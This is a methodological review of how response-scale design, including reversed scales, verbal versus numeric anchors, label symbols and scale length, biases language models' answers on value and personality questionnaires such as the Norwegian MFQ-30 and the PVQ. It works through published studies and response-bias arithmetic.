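Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, reversed the scale of a value questionnaire to check whether models' moral profiles depended on the format. Their main aim was to move those profiles closer to the Norwegian average.

The study tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, three models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two NorMistral models with 7 and 11 billion, which a University of Oslo group specialised for Norwegian. It compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians from a 2021 web panel. Answers in this version of the questionnaire run from 1 to 6, so the six items for each foundation add up to a score between 6 and 36.

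When the models were first asked to write a number, NorMistral wrote prose and the smallest Qwen model mostly repeated one digit. The ratings were then calculated as an average weighted by each model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 6. This method still depended on the prompt, as the smaller NorMistral model nearly always favoured "1" until "Svar:" (Norwegian for "Answer:") was added at the end.

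Each model answered every item separately on a forward scale, where 1 was low, and on a reversed scale, where 1 was high. Andersen and Dichas recoded the reversed ratings by subtracting them from 7. They describe the reversal in one place as reordering the labels and in another as flipping the digits. The meaning of each number changed, but it is unclear whether the labels also changed places.

On the two attention-check items, an attentive respondent should give a low rating to the moral relevance of being good at math and a high rating to a statement in the agreement part that nearly everyone accepts. A model passed an item if its rating fell on the correct side of the scale's midpoint. Andersen and Dichas calculated each model's probability of passing both items and required at least 92.2%, the share of the human sample that passes. In the conditions with separate items, any threshold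 between 37.2% and 93.8% would have given the same result, because no model's probability fell in that range.

Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed in both directions. The two NorMistral models and the smallest Qwen model failed. Qwen3-8B passed with a probability of 99% on the forward scale but only about 30% on the reversed one. Andersen and Dichas interpret this gap as a sign that the model was following the digits rather than the labels.

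Qwen3-8B's 30% pass rate is close to the 25% expected from a model that chooses a side at random for each item. If it had kept the digits it gave on the forward scale, recoding would have put both answers on the wrong side and it would almost never have passed. The reversed scale may therefore have made its answers erratic more than it exposed a fixed habit, though it's hard to tell from only two items.

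### How far the profiles moved

To compare a model with the human sample, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

Here **x** is the list of the model's five foundation scores, **μ** is the list of human averages, and **Σ** is the human covariance matrix, which describes how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations vary together. For a single foundation, *d*² is the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations, squared. For several foundations, *d*² also accounts for the correlations between them. For example, people who score high on care tend to score high on fairness too (a correlation of 0.61). On these two foundations alone, a model one standard deviation above average on both has a *d*² of 1.24, while a model one above on care and one below on fairness has a *d*² of 5.13, because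 few people score high on care and low on fairness.

The Norwegians' own distances from their average are a useful baseline. By the formula, their mean *d*² is 5, or 1 for each foundation.

| Model | Forward | Reversed | Two directions averaged | Averaged, with Norwegian persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | failed check | not calculated | 1.81 |

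Qwen3-14B's *d*² was nearly twice the Norwegians' mean on the forward scale and slightly below it on the reversed scale. Reversing the scale cut *d*² by 51% for Qwen3-14B and 48% for Gemma 4.

Those reductions are about as large as the effect the study set out to measure. For the last column, the models first read a persona describing an adult Norwegian on a web panel, living in a Nordic welfare society, with moderate moral views typical of the country. The persona reduced the averaged *d*² by 44% for Gemma 4 and 62% for Qwen3-14B. If researchers had given one model the forward scale and another the reversed one, they could easily have mistaken an effect of the format for a difference in values.

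The persona also raised Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check on the reversed scale from about 30% to about 98%. Andersen and Dichas conclude that, for some models, the questionnaire may not measure anything stable until the model has a respondent to imitate. A simpler explanation is that the persona's closing statement, which says this person answers the questions honestly and attentively, might have been enough on its own. They report no reversed-scale run with that statement removed from the persona.

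Most of the shift in Gemma 4's profile seems to have been a change in its average score. In the forward run, its care and fairness scores averaged 11 points higher than its loyalty, authority and purity scores, and the gap was still about 11 points after averaging the two directions. Centring each profile on its mean would therefore have removed much of the effect, but the *d*² values use uncentred scores.

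These results come from small models, and only two of them gave usable answers in both directions without a persona. Andersen and Dichas ran each condition once. Repeating a run would not have changed the probabilities, but rewording the prompt might have. They acknowledge that the scores and distances depend on the words just before the answer. The averages have no error bars. When they put all the items into one prompt, only Gemma 4 produced readable answers in both directions, for 27 of 32 items forward and 19 reversed.

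### Why researchers average the two directions

The reason for averaging follows from the response-bias equation. Suppose that a model's rating on a forward 1–6 scale is *θ* + *b*, where *b* is a pull towards high numbers. On the reversed scale, its answer without any pull would be 7 − *θ*, and the pull raises this to 7 − *θ* + *b*. Recoding gives

7 − (7 − *θ* + *b*) = *θ* − *b*

The average of *θ* + *b* and *θ* − *b* is *θ*, and half the difference between them is *b*. If the researcher also reversed the list, *b* includes any tendency to choose answers near the end of the list.

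Gemma 4's care score was 34.7 on the forward scale and 33.0 after averaging, so its reversed score must have been about 31.3. This makes *θ* 33.0 and *b* 1.7. Over six items, *b* comes to 0.28 points per item, and the two directions differ by 0.57 points per item. This difference is larger than the effect of the chatbot conversation in Rahman and colleagues' study, although that study used the PVQ-RR. The Norwegian average for care is 26.7, so Gemma 4 scored higher than Norwegians in both directions, by 8.0 points on the forward scale and about 4.6 on the reversed scale.

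The average is closer to the truth than either run only if the pull is equally strong in both directions. The pull could be unequal in at least two ways, and Andersen and Dichas do not claim that the average is closer.

The scale's upper limit can make both estimates too low. If the rating without the pull (*θ*) is 5.8 and the pull (*b*) is 0.5, the forward rating should be 6.3 but stops at 6.0, while the reversed rating falls to 5.3. The average is then 5.65 instead of 5.8, and the estimated pull is 0.35 instead of 0.5. Gemma 4's forward care score was equivalent to 5.78 per item, so the limit may well have lowered it. In that case, 33.0 underestimates its care score without the pull.

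The pull may also lead towards one particular answer instead of adding a constant amount. Suppose that a model chooses the last answer in the list with probability *w*, whatever the item, and otherwise answers according to *θ*. With list and numbers both reversed, its scores are

- forward: (1 − *w*)*θ* + 6*w*
- reversed and recoded: (1 − *w*)*θ* + *w*
- average: (1 − *w*)*θ* + 3.5*w*

The average is now a mixture of *θ* and the middle of the scale. With *w* = 0.2, two values would change as follows.

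| Value | *θ* | Forward | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Power | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Averaging keeps the order of the values but shrinks the gap between them by a fifth, from 3.5 to 2.8, and centring does not restore it. A pull towards any fixed number has the same effect on the average. The result is worse if the researcher reverses only the numbers and the model tends to choose the last option in the list. "Very much like me" is then last both times, so benevolence scores 5.6 and power 2.8 in both versions, and averaging removes none of the distortion. Andersen and Dichas mention a preference for the last answer (recency bias) as one reason why their averages could be wrong.

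In the extreme case, *w* is 1 and the model gives the same digit every time. Always answering "5" scores 30 on each foundation on the forward scale and 12 on the reversed one, for an average of 21. This flat profile contains no information about values, yet its *d*² from the Norwegian average, calculated from the published means, standard deviations and correlations, is about 3.8. That is close to Gemma 4's 3.65 and far below Qwen3-14B's 6.26. A model can therefore look fairly human after averaging even if it ignored the content of every item, so it makes sense that Andersen and Dichas averaged only the models that passed the attention check in both directions.

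### What the PVQ results reveal

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied the same correction to the PVQ in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 to eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The six answers were phrases without numbers, listed from high to low in one prompt and from low to high in the other. Averaging the results from the two prompts could therefore cancel only a bias towards certain positions in the list.

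The paper gives averaged scores, and the results for each prompt are in data files released with the code. Some of the averages are still enough to work out the individual answers. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 6, so an average of exactly 6 is possible only if the model chose "Very much like me" on every item in both directions. Qwen3-30B scored 6.00 on five values (achievement, benevolence, hedonism, self-direction and stimulation), so reversing the list changed none of its answers to the 18 items that measure them.

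Other answers did change. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.50 on hedonism, and the paper's figures for the variation between items show that each of the three hedonism items had this same average. An average of 1.5 can come only from a 1 and a 2, so reversing the list moved every one of these ratings by a point. The same reasoning applies to the following values:

| Model | Value | Items that moved by one point |
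|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hedonism | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tradition | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Power | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hedonism | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Power | 3 of 3 |

The models gave their most probable answer each time, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the changes. One point is a fifth of the range, so a one-point shift in the score for a whole value would be large. The averages do not show whether all the items for a value moved the same way, and some changes could have cancelled out.

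The effect also varied within a model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.00 on power, so none of its power ratings moved, but all its hedonism and tradition ratings did. This pattern can arise if the pull depends on the item, or if a constant pull acts on whole-number ratings whose underlying positions differ. In both cases, the two scale directions give different centred profiles.

The averaged profiles also show how much response bias this correction could leave behind. The mean of the ten value scores is 1.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, which rejected most descriptions, and 5.3 for Qwen3-30B, which accepted most of them. A preference for the first or last answer cannot explain these levels, because a model that followed only the position would average 3.5. Either the two models differ greatly in how much they value everything, or one tends to reject descriptions and the other to accept them, regardless of content.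 Reversing the list cannot detect such a tendency.

All these value-questionnaire results come from open models, not from the leading proprietary systems of 2026. Meyer and colleagues included proprietary models in their personality tests, but they analyzed the reversed answers using correlations between items, which do not measure how far a reversal moves a value score.

### Earlier experiments with personality tests and surveys

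Researchers noticed the effect of scale direction on personality tests before they tested it on value questionnaires. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave a 300-item personality test to ChatGPT and three of Meta's Llama 2 models. They used three prompts from earlier studies, adapted to five-point scales. One listed phrases lettered A to E, another listed numbered phrases, and the third stated only that 1 meant "agree" and 5 meant "disagree". Each prompt also had a version with the scale reversed. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which reversing the answers did not change people's personality scores.

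With the lettered prompt, ChatGPT's average score for extraversion fell from 4.57 to 4.02 after the scale was reversed. The standard deviation across the 60 extraversion items fell from 0.62 to 0.13, so almost every item had the same score. Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items with this reversed prompt. A pull that added the same amount to every score would shift the scores without making them so alike. These results look more like a pull towards one fixed answer, which averaging the two directions corrects poorly.

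The largest differences that Gupta and colleagues point out are harder to interpret. With the prompt that defined only 1 and 5, ChatGPT scored 2.57 on openness in the original direction and 3.60 in the reversed one. The two scores add up to about 6, as do those for each of the other four traits (5.90 to 6.07). Recoding a five-point rating means subtracting it from 6, so this pattern has two possible explanations. If the published scores are already recoded, ChatGPT chose nearly the same numbers on average in both directions, regardless of what they meant. If they are not, ChatGPT reversed its numbers correctly and the direction had almost no effect. The paper does not describe a recoding step, so these differences could be evidence of either a strong effect or hardly any.

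The significance tests do not establish whether scale direction changes the scores. Gupta and colleagues report that 29 of 30 comparisons for ChatGPT were statistically significant, but half of the 30 compared different prompts in the original direction. The other half should test direction, but the paper describes them inconsistently. One part pairs each prompt with its own reversed version, while another pairs the reversed prompts with one another. Their general conclusion that psychometric tests are unreliable for models is also stronger than some later results support. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability across item and prompt variations.

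*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) isolated the effect of a label more clearly. The researchers asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire on topics such as health insurance and employment. They presented the answers in every possible order, or in a sample of orders where there were too many, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to the content would choose each letter equally often on average. All the models deviated substantially from this, and those with up to a few billion parameters were especially likely to choose "A". The preference for "A" remained when the researchers moved that letter to random places in the list, so the label itself influenced the models' choices, apart from any effect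 of coming first.

One of their examples shows what averaging does to such answers. The model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past twelve months. With "Yes" as option A, it gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "No" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15, so its apparent opinion comes almost entirely from the letter. After rescaling, the probability of "Yes" is 88% in the first order and 16% in the second, and the average is 52%.

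After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer options, the answers of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, were close to an even split on every question. The answers of instruction-trained models varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census data. Even GPT-4, which matched the census best, gave answers closer to an even split on 19 of the 25 questions.

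Census questions are about personal facts that a language model does not have, so an even split may be a reasonable response. The equivalent on a value questionnaire would be a flat profile at the middle of the scale. The models that passed the Norwegian attention check did not produce such a profile, and neither did most of the models that answered the PVQ.

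## Verbal and numeric anchors

Reversing a scale keeps its anchors and changes only their arrangement. Researchers can also keep the direction and change the anchors, for instance by deleting the phrases and asking for a number from 1 to 6. This changes what the model reads and often what it has to write, and either change can affect the score.

### Five ways to label the same scale

| Form | What the model reads | What it writes |
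|---|---|---|
| Every point worded | Six numbered lines, from "1 = Not like me at all" to "6 = Very much like me" | A digit |
| Only the ends worded | "1 means Not like me at all and 6 means Very much like me" | A digit |
| Numbers alone | "Rate the likeness from 1 to 6" | A digit |
| Letters | Six phrases lettered A to F | A letter |
| Phrases alone | Six phrases without numbers or letters | A phrase |

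*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) pairs numbers with phrases in its prompts. Rozen and colleagues put verbal labels only on the ends of the PVQ-RR scale, Lee, Lee and Cho used letters, and Song and colleagues used only phrases. Many prompts require a digit whatever the format of the scale. For example, the template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) requires a single integer.

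Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps, which *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement and maps that judgement to the scale. Anchors mainly affect the last step. Language models may not follow these steps, but the list is a useful description of the task.

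If a scale has only phrases, the model just has to choose the one that fits. If the phrases are numbered or lettered, it also has to write the right symbol, and it can get that wrong even after choosing the right phrase. If only the ends of the scale have words, the model has to infer what 2, 3, 4 and 5 mean. If the scale has only numbers, the model also has to assume that a higher number means greater similarity, so a researcher can't reverse the scale without adding at least one word to it.

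A model's preference for certain digits can change its rating only when it answers in digits, such as "4", rather than in phrases, such as "Somewhat like me". A general tendency to write "4" makes that rating more likely. Numbers printed beside phrases could still change how the model interprets them, and a model may also favour certain phrases.

### The unequal wording of the PVQ

On the PVQ, the boundary between rejection and acceptance is lower in the wording than in the numbers. The first two answers are "Not like me at all" and "Not like me", and the other four all express some likeness, so the wording puts the boundary between points 2 and 3. The midpoint of the numbers is 3.5, between points 3 and 4. If a researcher deletes the phrases, the model no longer has any information about where the boundary in the wording was.

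Suppose a model's judgement of an item can lie anywhere from −1 (completely unlike me) to +1 (completely like me). With the phrases, the two that deny likeness divide the range below 0 equally, and the four that affirm it divide the range above 0 equally. Without the phrases, the model could interpret "1 to 6" in at least two ways. It could spread the six numbers evenly from −1 to +1, or it could take 1 to mean no likeness and spread them from 0 to +1, so that every negative judgement becomes a 1.

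| Judgement | With phrases | Numbers from unlike to like | Numbers from no likeness to full likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| +0.1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| +0.4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| +0.7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| +0.9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the model treats the numbers as a scale from unlike to like, deleting the phrases leaves each rating the same or raises it by one point. When judgements are spread evenly between −1 and +1, the average rating rises from 3.0 to 3.5. If the model instead treats the numbers as a scale from no likeness to full likeness, each rating stays the same or falls, and the average for the same judgements drops from 3.0 to 2.25.

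Both changes move judgements near 0 most and those at the ends hardly at all, so centring would not restore the original profile. In the table, the ratings for −0.2 and +0.9 are four points apart with the phrases, three on the first reading of the numbers and five on the second, so deleting the phrases could compress a profile or stretch it.

This is a prediction, because no available study has given the same models the PVQ with and without its phrases. Comparing the profiles published by Rozen and colleagues and by Lee, Lee and Cho would not test it reliably, since the two studies used different models and instructions. A model could also recognise the item from its training data and supply the standard phrases, so deleting them might change little.

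### Signed numbers

Researchers can use negative numbers to show respondents that a scale runs between opposites. A scale from −3 to +3 has seven points, like one from 1 to 7, but the points below its midpoint are negative.

The finding that a scale's numbers change people's answers goes back to a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (not Shalom Schwartz, who designed the PVQ). *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of how rating scales affect models that score texts, summarises the human research. In the 1991 study, people saw the same words at both ends of the scale, numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. They chose the lower half less often when the scale ran from −5 to +5. In 2007, Roger Tourangeau and colleagues similarly found that numbering seven points from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

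This happens because the numbers change what the low end of the scale means. Next to a 0, "not at all" suggests that a quality is absent, but next to a −5 it suggests the opposite quality, which fewer people want to claim. These are the same two readings as in the PVQ example. If models respond as people do, they should tend to read a signed scale as running from unlike to like, and give higher ratings on it than on an unsigned scale that they read as degrees of likeness.

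Signed numbers do not fit the PVQ's own phrases well. Numbering the six answers −3, −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3 would attach −1 to "A little like me", even though that answer says the person is similar. Signed numbers also make it harder to read a rating from the model's probabilities, because many models split "−3" into a minus sign and a digit, so the first token shows only that the rating is negative. Experiments with signed scales on models have so far tested how models score texts, not how they answer value questionnaires.

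### Which digits models prefer

A researcher can find out which digits a model favours by asking a question for which no number is a better answer than any other. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 families of open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, for a random whole number between 1 and an upper limit of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. Ansari calculated each model's probability for every possible answer, so the results contain no sampling error. For 15 of the families, Ansari could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

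The table gives the results for the two shortest ranges. The counts refer to combinations of a model and a prompt format, and the other figures are medians.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite number from 1 to 5 | 3, in 13 of 16 | 3, in 30 of 33 |
| Favourite number from 1 to 10 | 7, in 11 of 16 | 7, in 28 of 33 |
| Probability of 1 on the 1–5 range, relative to an average inner number | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
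| Probability of 5 on the 1–5 range, relative to an average inner number | 0.60 | 0.0007 |
| Distance from an even choice on the 1–5 range (at most 0.80) | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Base models already choose 3 and 7 more often than other numbers, and the end numbers less often. Instruction tuning makes both tendencies much stronger, and tuned models almost never choose an end number. On the range from 1 to 30, the tuned version's choices were less evenly spread than the base version's in all 15 families, but the most frequent choice varied much more between models. The most common one, 17, was the most frequent choice in only 14 of 33 cases. Tuning therefore seems to concentrate each model's choices without leading all models to the same number.

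Models' preferences for particular digits may be much weaker on a questionnaire than when they are asked for a random number. A model asked for a random number has reason to avoid obvious choices such as 1 and 5, but on the PVQ those numbers have meanings that can fit an item well. Ansari did not test a 1–6 or 1–7 range, so the favourite digit on a six-point scale is unknown. A digit preference should matter most when the item gives the model little reason to choose one rating over another.

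If a preference for the digit 3 did affect a five-point questionnaire, reversing the scale would not reveal it. Suppose the preference determines a fifth of the answers and the item determines the rest. A value that would otherwise score 4.5 gets 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.2, and one that would score 2.0 gets 2.2, so the gap shrinks from 2.5 points to 2.0. On the reversed scale, the researcher recodes 3 as 6 − 3 = 3, so the scores are the same and the model appears unaffected by scale direction. On a six-point scale, no digit recodes to itself. A preference for 4 would count as a 4 in one direction and a 3 in the other, so reversing the scale would produce a small difference in the scores.

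Avoiding the end numbers would also narrow a profile, but in Rozen and colleagues' study, GPT-4's PVQ-RR profile was wider than the human one. Whatever the cause, an instruction-tuned model can use the ends of a scale when the question warrants it.

Studies that simulate groups of people report a different kind of narrowness. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that when researchers ask directly for numbers, simulated respondents differ far less from one another than real people do. It recommends letting the model answer in its own words and comparing the text with a reference statement for each point of the scale. Anchors still matter with this method, because the reference statements take over their role. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* found that everyday descriptions of behaviour worked much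 better as reference statements than formal survey phrases.

### What happens when researchers swap the labels

An early experiment suggested that labels hardly matter. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality test with five answers per item. They used five versions of the instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five label styles (a, A, i, I and 1) and two scale directions, giving 2,500 combinations. Every label was accompanied by a phrase.

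Huang and colleagues compared the average trait scores for each version of each factor with the averages for the other settings. Only 7 of the 135 comparisons showed a difference of more than 0.15 points. Across all settings, the standard deviation of a trait score was 0.3 or 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. The scores also stayed fairly stable when the researchers repeated the test every two weeks for about four months. They concluded that the test's reliability was satisfactory for GPT-3.5.

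However, a comparison of averages can miss a preference for high digits. Each kind of label appeared equally often in both directions, so the preference would cancel out in the average for digits. Comparing the two directions across all labels would dilute it, because only a fifth of the settings used digits. If reversing the scale moved scores by 0.7 points with digits and not at all with other labels, the average difference would be only 0.14. The reverse-keyed items in the Big Five Inventory would obscure the preference further.

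The comparison with people also makes the model's scores look too stable. People's scores vary mostly because the people themselves differ, whereas the 2,500 settings all measured the same model. A standard deviation of 0.3 may be small compared with the differences between people but large compared with the differences between two chatbots.

Another 77 settings, about 3% of the total, gave clearly unusual profiles. According to Huang and colleagues, nearly all of them were in Arabic or Chinese and used digits, with 1 for strong agreement. Only 50 settings combine all three features, so at least 27 of the unusual ones must lack at least one. The pattern still makes sense, because the model had to use a low digit for strong agreement. Qwen3-8B had similar trouble when Andersen and Dichas reversed the digits on the Norwegian MFQ-30.

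A later study, *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026), found larger effects. The researchers gave the Big Five Inventory and a test of three antisocial traits to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered as five personas. The researchers used five versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the item and the answer symbols, mostly drawn from published studies and all meant to be equivalent. The five sets of symbols were 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5.

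Schwager and colleagues compared pairs of prompts by measuring how far, in scale points, the probabilities of the five answers under one prompt had to move to match those under the other. On the Big Five Inventory, two prompts with the same meaning differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the symbols or the instructions moved the answers further than rewording the item or the persona. The Llama models were especially sensitive to symbols and the Qwen models to instructions. For many items, these four supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did.

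The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose a model always answers 3 when the labels are digits, but answers 2 half the time and 4 half the time when they are letters. The average is 3 in both cases, so a trait score would not change, but the two sets of answers are a full point apart on the measure that Schwager and colleagues used. Shifts on separate items can also cancel out in a trait score. The figures from Schwager and colleagues are therefore an upper limit on how far the average rating could move. The earlier study averaged over hundreds of settings, so its results give little evidence of the score from any one prompt.

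The models differed too, and larger models may be less affected by a change of symbols. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) swapped the option labels on a Ukrainian multiple-choice law test for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points, whether the models were given the question or only the options. This is encouraging, but accuracy is a poor measure of label preferences. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always chooses the first option scores 25% whatever its label is. Legal questions also have right answers, so a capable model relies less on its response habits than it does when rating a statement such as "It is important to her to have a good time", which has no right answer.

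### Presenting the questions and reading the answers

The choice of anchor also limits how a researcher can read the answer, since token probabilities suit digits and letters better than phrases. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) introduced software that varies how models receive a questionnaire and how researchers extract the answers. They tested it by having models imitate real survey participants, so their results measure how closely the models matched human answers, not the models' own values.

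In one experiment, ten models imitated 7,530 Americans who had rated 16 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Putting all the questions in one prompt, instead of asking each in a new conversation, brought the answers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about 8% closer to the real distributions within demographic groups. It made little difference to the accuracy of individual predictions. The smallest Gemma model, however, did better with separate questions.

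Kreutner and colleagues draw on *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) for how to read a model's answers. That paper compared eight methods on 32 million simulated answers. Methods that read first-token probabilities often matched people poorly. Restricting the model's output to the permitted answers predicted individuals better, and asking the model to write down a probability for every answer matched groups best. Both papers advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. That advice does not necessarily apply to studies of a model's own values, such as the Norwegian MFQ-30 study, but the findings mean that a probability-weighted rating may differ from a written one.

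Ahnert and colleagues also compared options given as phrases alone with lettered options. They measured group-level error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. Kreutner and colleagues report that letters increased this share by 2.2 percentage points on the one survey with a rating scale, and by 1.0 point or less on three surveys about voting. The method of reading the answers mattered more. On one of the voting surveys, reading first-token probabilities instead of restricting the output increased the share by 19.4 points.

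Small differences in these averages can hide many changed answers. Ahnert and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same answer to four versions of a question, with phrases or letters and in either order. They used Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With restricted output, kappa was 0.74 for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, 0.49 for those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.18 for those with 1 to 3 billion. The small models' answers depended heavily on the format, although these figures do not separate the effect of letters from that of order. Measuring closeness to human data can also fail to reveal a shift in a score, because a rating half a point too high is as close to the human rating as one half a point too low.

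### Are phrases without labels more stable?

In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) use phrases alone, without numbers or letters, on the PVQ-40 and two other questionnaires. They believe this makes models less sensitive to the prompt, citing two earlier papers, but did not test the claim themselves.

Huang and colleagues compared five kinds of label but had no condition without labels. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) measured how often eight models changed their answers when the researchers altered the instructions, reversed the options or paraphrased the items. None of these three tests compares labelled with unlabelled answers either. Reversing the options had the largest effect on the Big Five Inventory, with a sensitivity of 62%. The paper's own personality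 test was less sensitive, at about 34%, but it replaces ratings with a choice among four lettered courses of action, so its greater stability can't be attributed to removing labels.

The comparison by Ahnert and colleagues is more direct evidence. Averaged over the four surveys, phrases on their own predicted both individual answers and group distributions slightly better than lettered options did. The study did not compare phrases with digits, the usual labels on a value questionnaire.

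Phrases are still worth using because they prevent a preference for a digit or letter from deciding the answer. But a preference for a particular phrase or position in the list can still affect it. Reversing the list changed some PVQ ratings even when Song and colleagues used phrases alone. The wording of the phrases can matter as well. When Lim and colleagues had models answer as invented people, they changed "Not like me" to "Not like them" because it gave better results.

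## The number of scale points

A researcher who lengthens a response scale has to add anchors as well as points, and an odd number of points may introduce a neutral midpoint. In most comparisons, the short and long scales therefore differ in more than length. These comparisons still give some idea of how much the number of points matters and which changes in length are probably harmless.

### What extra points add and cost

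A longer scale lets a respondent express smaller differences. But its neighbouring answers are harder to tell apart, so the choice between them depends more on chance or habit.

Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated this trade-off. Each simulated person had a true score, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The program added random error to that score and used evenly spaced cut-points to turn the result into an answer. When the error was the same for every scale length, longer scales recovered the true scores better, but the benefit levelled off between five and ten points. When the error grew with the number of points, accuracy peaked at a length that depended on how fast the error grew.

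| Standard deviation of the error, from 2 points to 20 | Best number of points |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 2.0 | 4 |

Averaging three items, the number that the PVQ-RR has for each value, made the scores more accurate but did not change the best length.

These results fit the common practice of using five to seven points, although experiments with people have not settled which number is best. *Four Years in Review* (2020), a review of rating scales in research on robots, found no consensus. It cites one study that recommends four to six options and another in which answer quality fell with more than eleven. In one of the larger tests, the psychologist Leonard Simms and his team gave the Big Five Inventory to more than 1,300 people, varying the number of options between groups. Simms doubts that having more than six options helps much, according to the University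 at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019).

Some reasons for short scales apply only to people, who get tired and can hold only a few options in mind. A model that receives each item in a new prompt does not get tired, but long scales cause other problems. For example, the favourite random numbers in Ansari's experiment, 3 out of 5 and 7 out of 10, have normalised scores of 0.50 and 0.67. If such a preference decided a fifth of the answers on a questionnaire, moving from five points to ten would raise the average score by about 0.03 even if nothing else changed. Scales that go up to 10 also make it harder to read ratings from probabilities, because some models split "10" into "1" and "0", so the lowest and highest answers start with the same token.

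### Two answers or a scale from 0 to 10

The evidence closest to a value questionnaire comes from Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", to five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). For most statements, each model answered as about 30 people, using profiles based on a US social survey, so the results show how models portray people, which may differ from how they describe themselves.

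The models either chose between supporting and opposing a statement or rated their support from 0 to 10. To compare the formats, Lu and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as support and randomly assigned each rating of 5 to support or opposition.

| Format | Share of answers in support |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| Yes or no | 60.7% |
| 1 = support, 0 = oppose | 65.7% |
| 0 = support, 1 = oppose | 58.7% |

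The last two rows differ only in scale direction. Their average is 62.2%, about 12 percentage points below the share on the 0–10 scale. A preference for the word "no" cannot explain this gap, because neither format contains the word. A preference for one of the digits cannot explain it either, because averaging the two directions would cancel it out.

Value statements have no correct answer, so this experiment cannot show which format is more accurate. Lu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 213 news headlines that people had already rated from negative to positive. The models either rated each headline from 1 to 6 or chose between the letters K and L, which stood for positive and negative and swapped meanings in half the trials. The models gave positive answers 39.9% of the time with ratings and 24.6% of the time with letters. Compared with the human ratings, the letter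 choices were too negative, while the 1–6 ratings had no consistent bias.

The wording also had an effect, as the positive share rose to 59.3% when "No" meant that a headline was positive. This resembles the preference for "no" that Braun reported. People may instead prefer "yes". Lu and colleagues cite a study in Honduras in which people were 13% more likely to answer "yes" when they had only two options.

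The gap for value statements may come partly from the cut-off at 5. A model might give a 6 to statements it weakly supports but say "yes" only to statements it would rate 7 or higher. Its answers would be consistent, but the researchers would count more support on the long scale than on the short one. A two-point PVQ would have the same problem, mainly for values with ratings near the middle of the scale.

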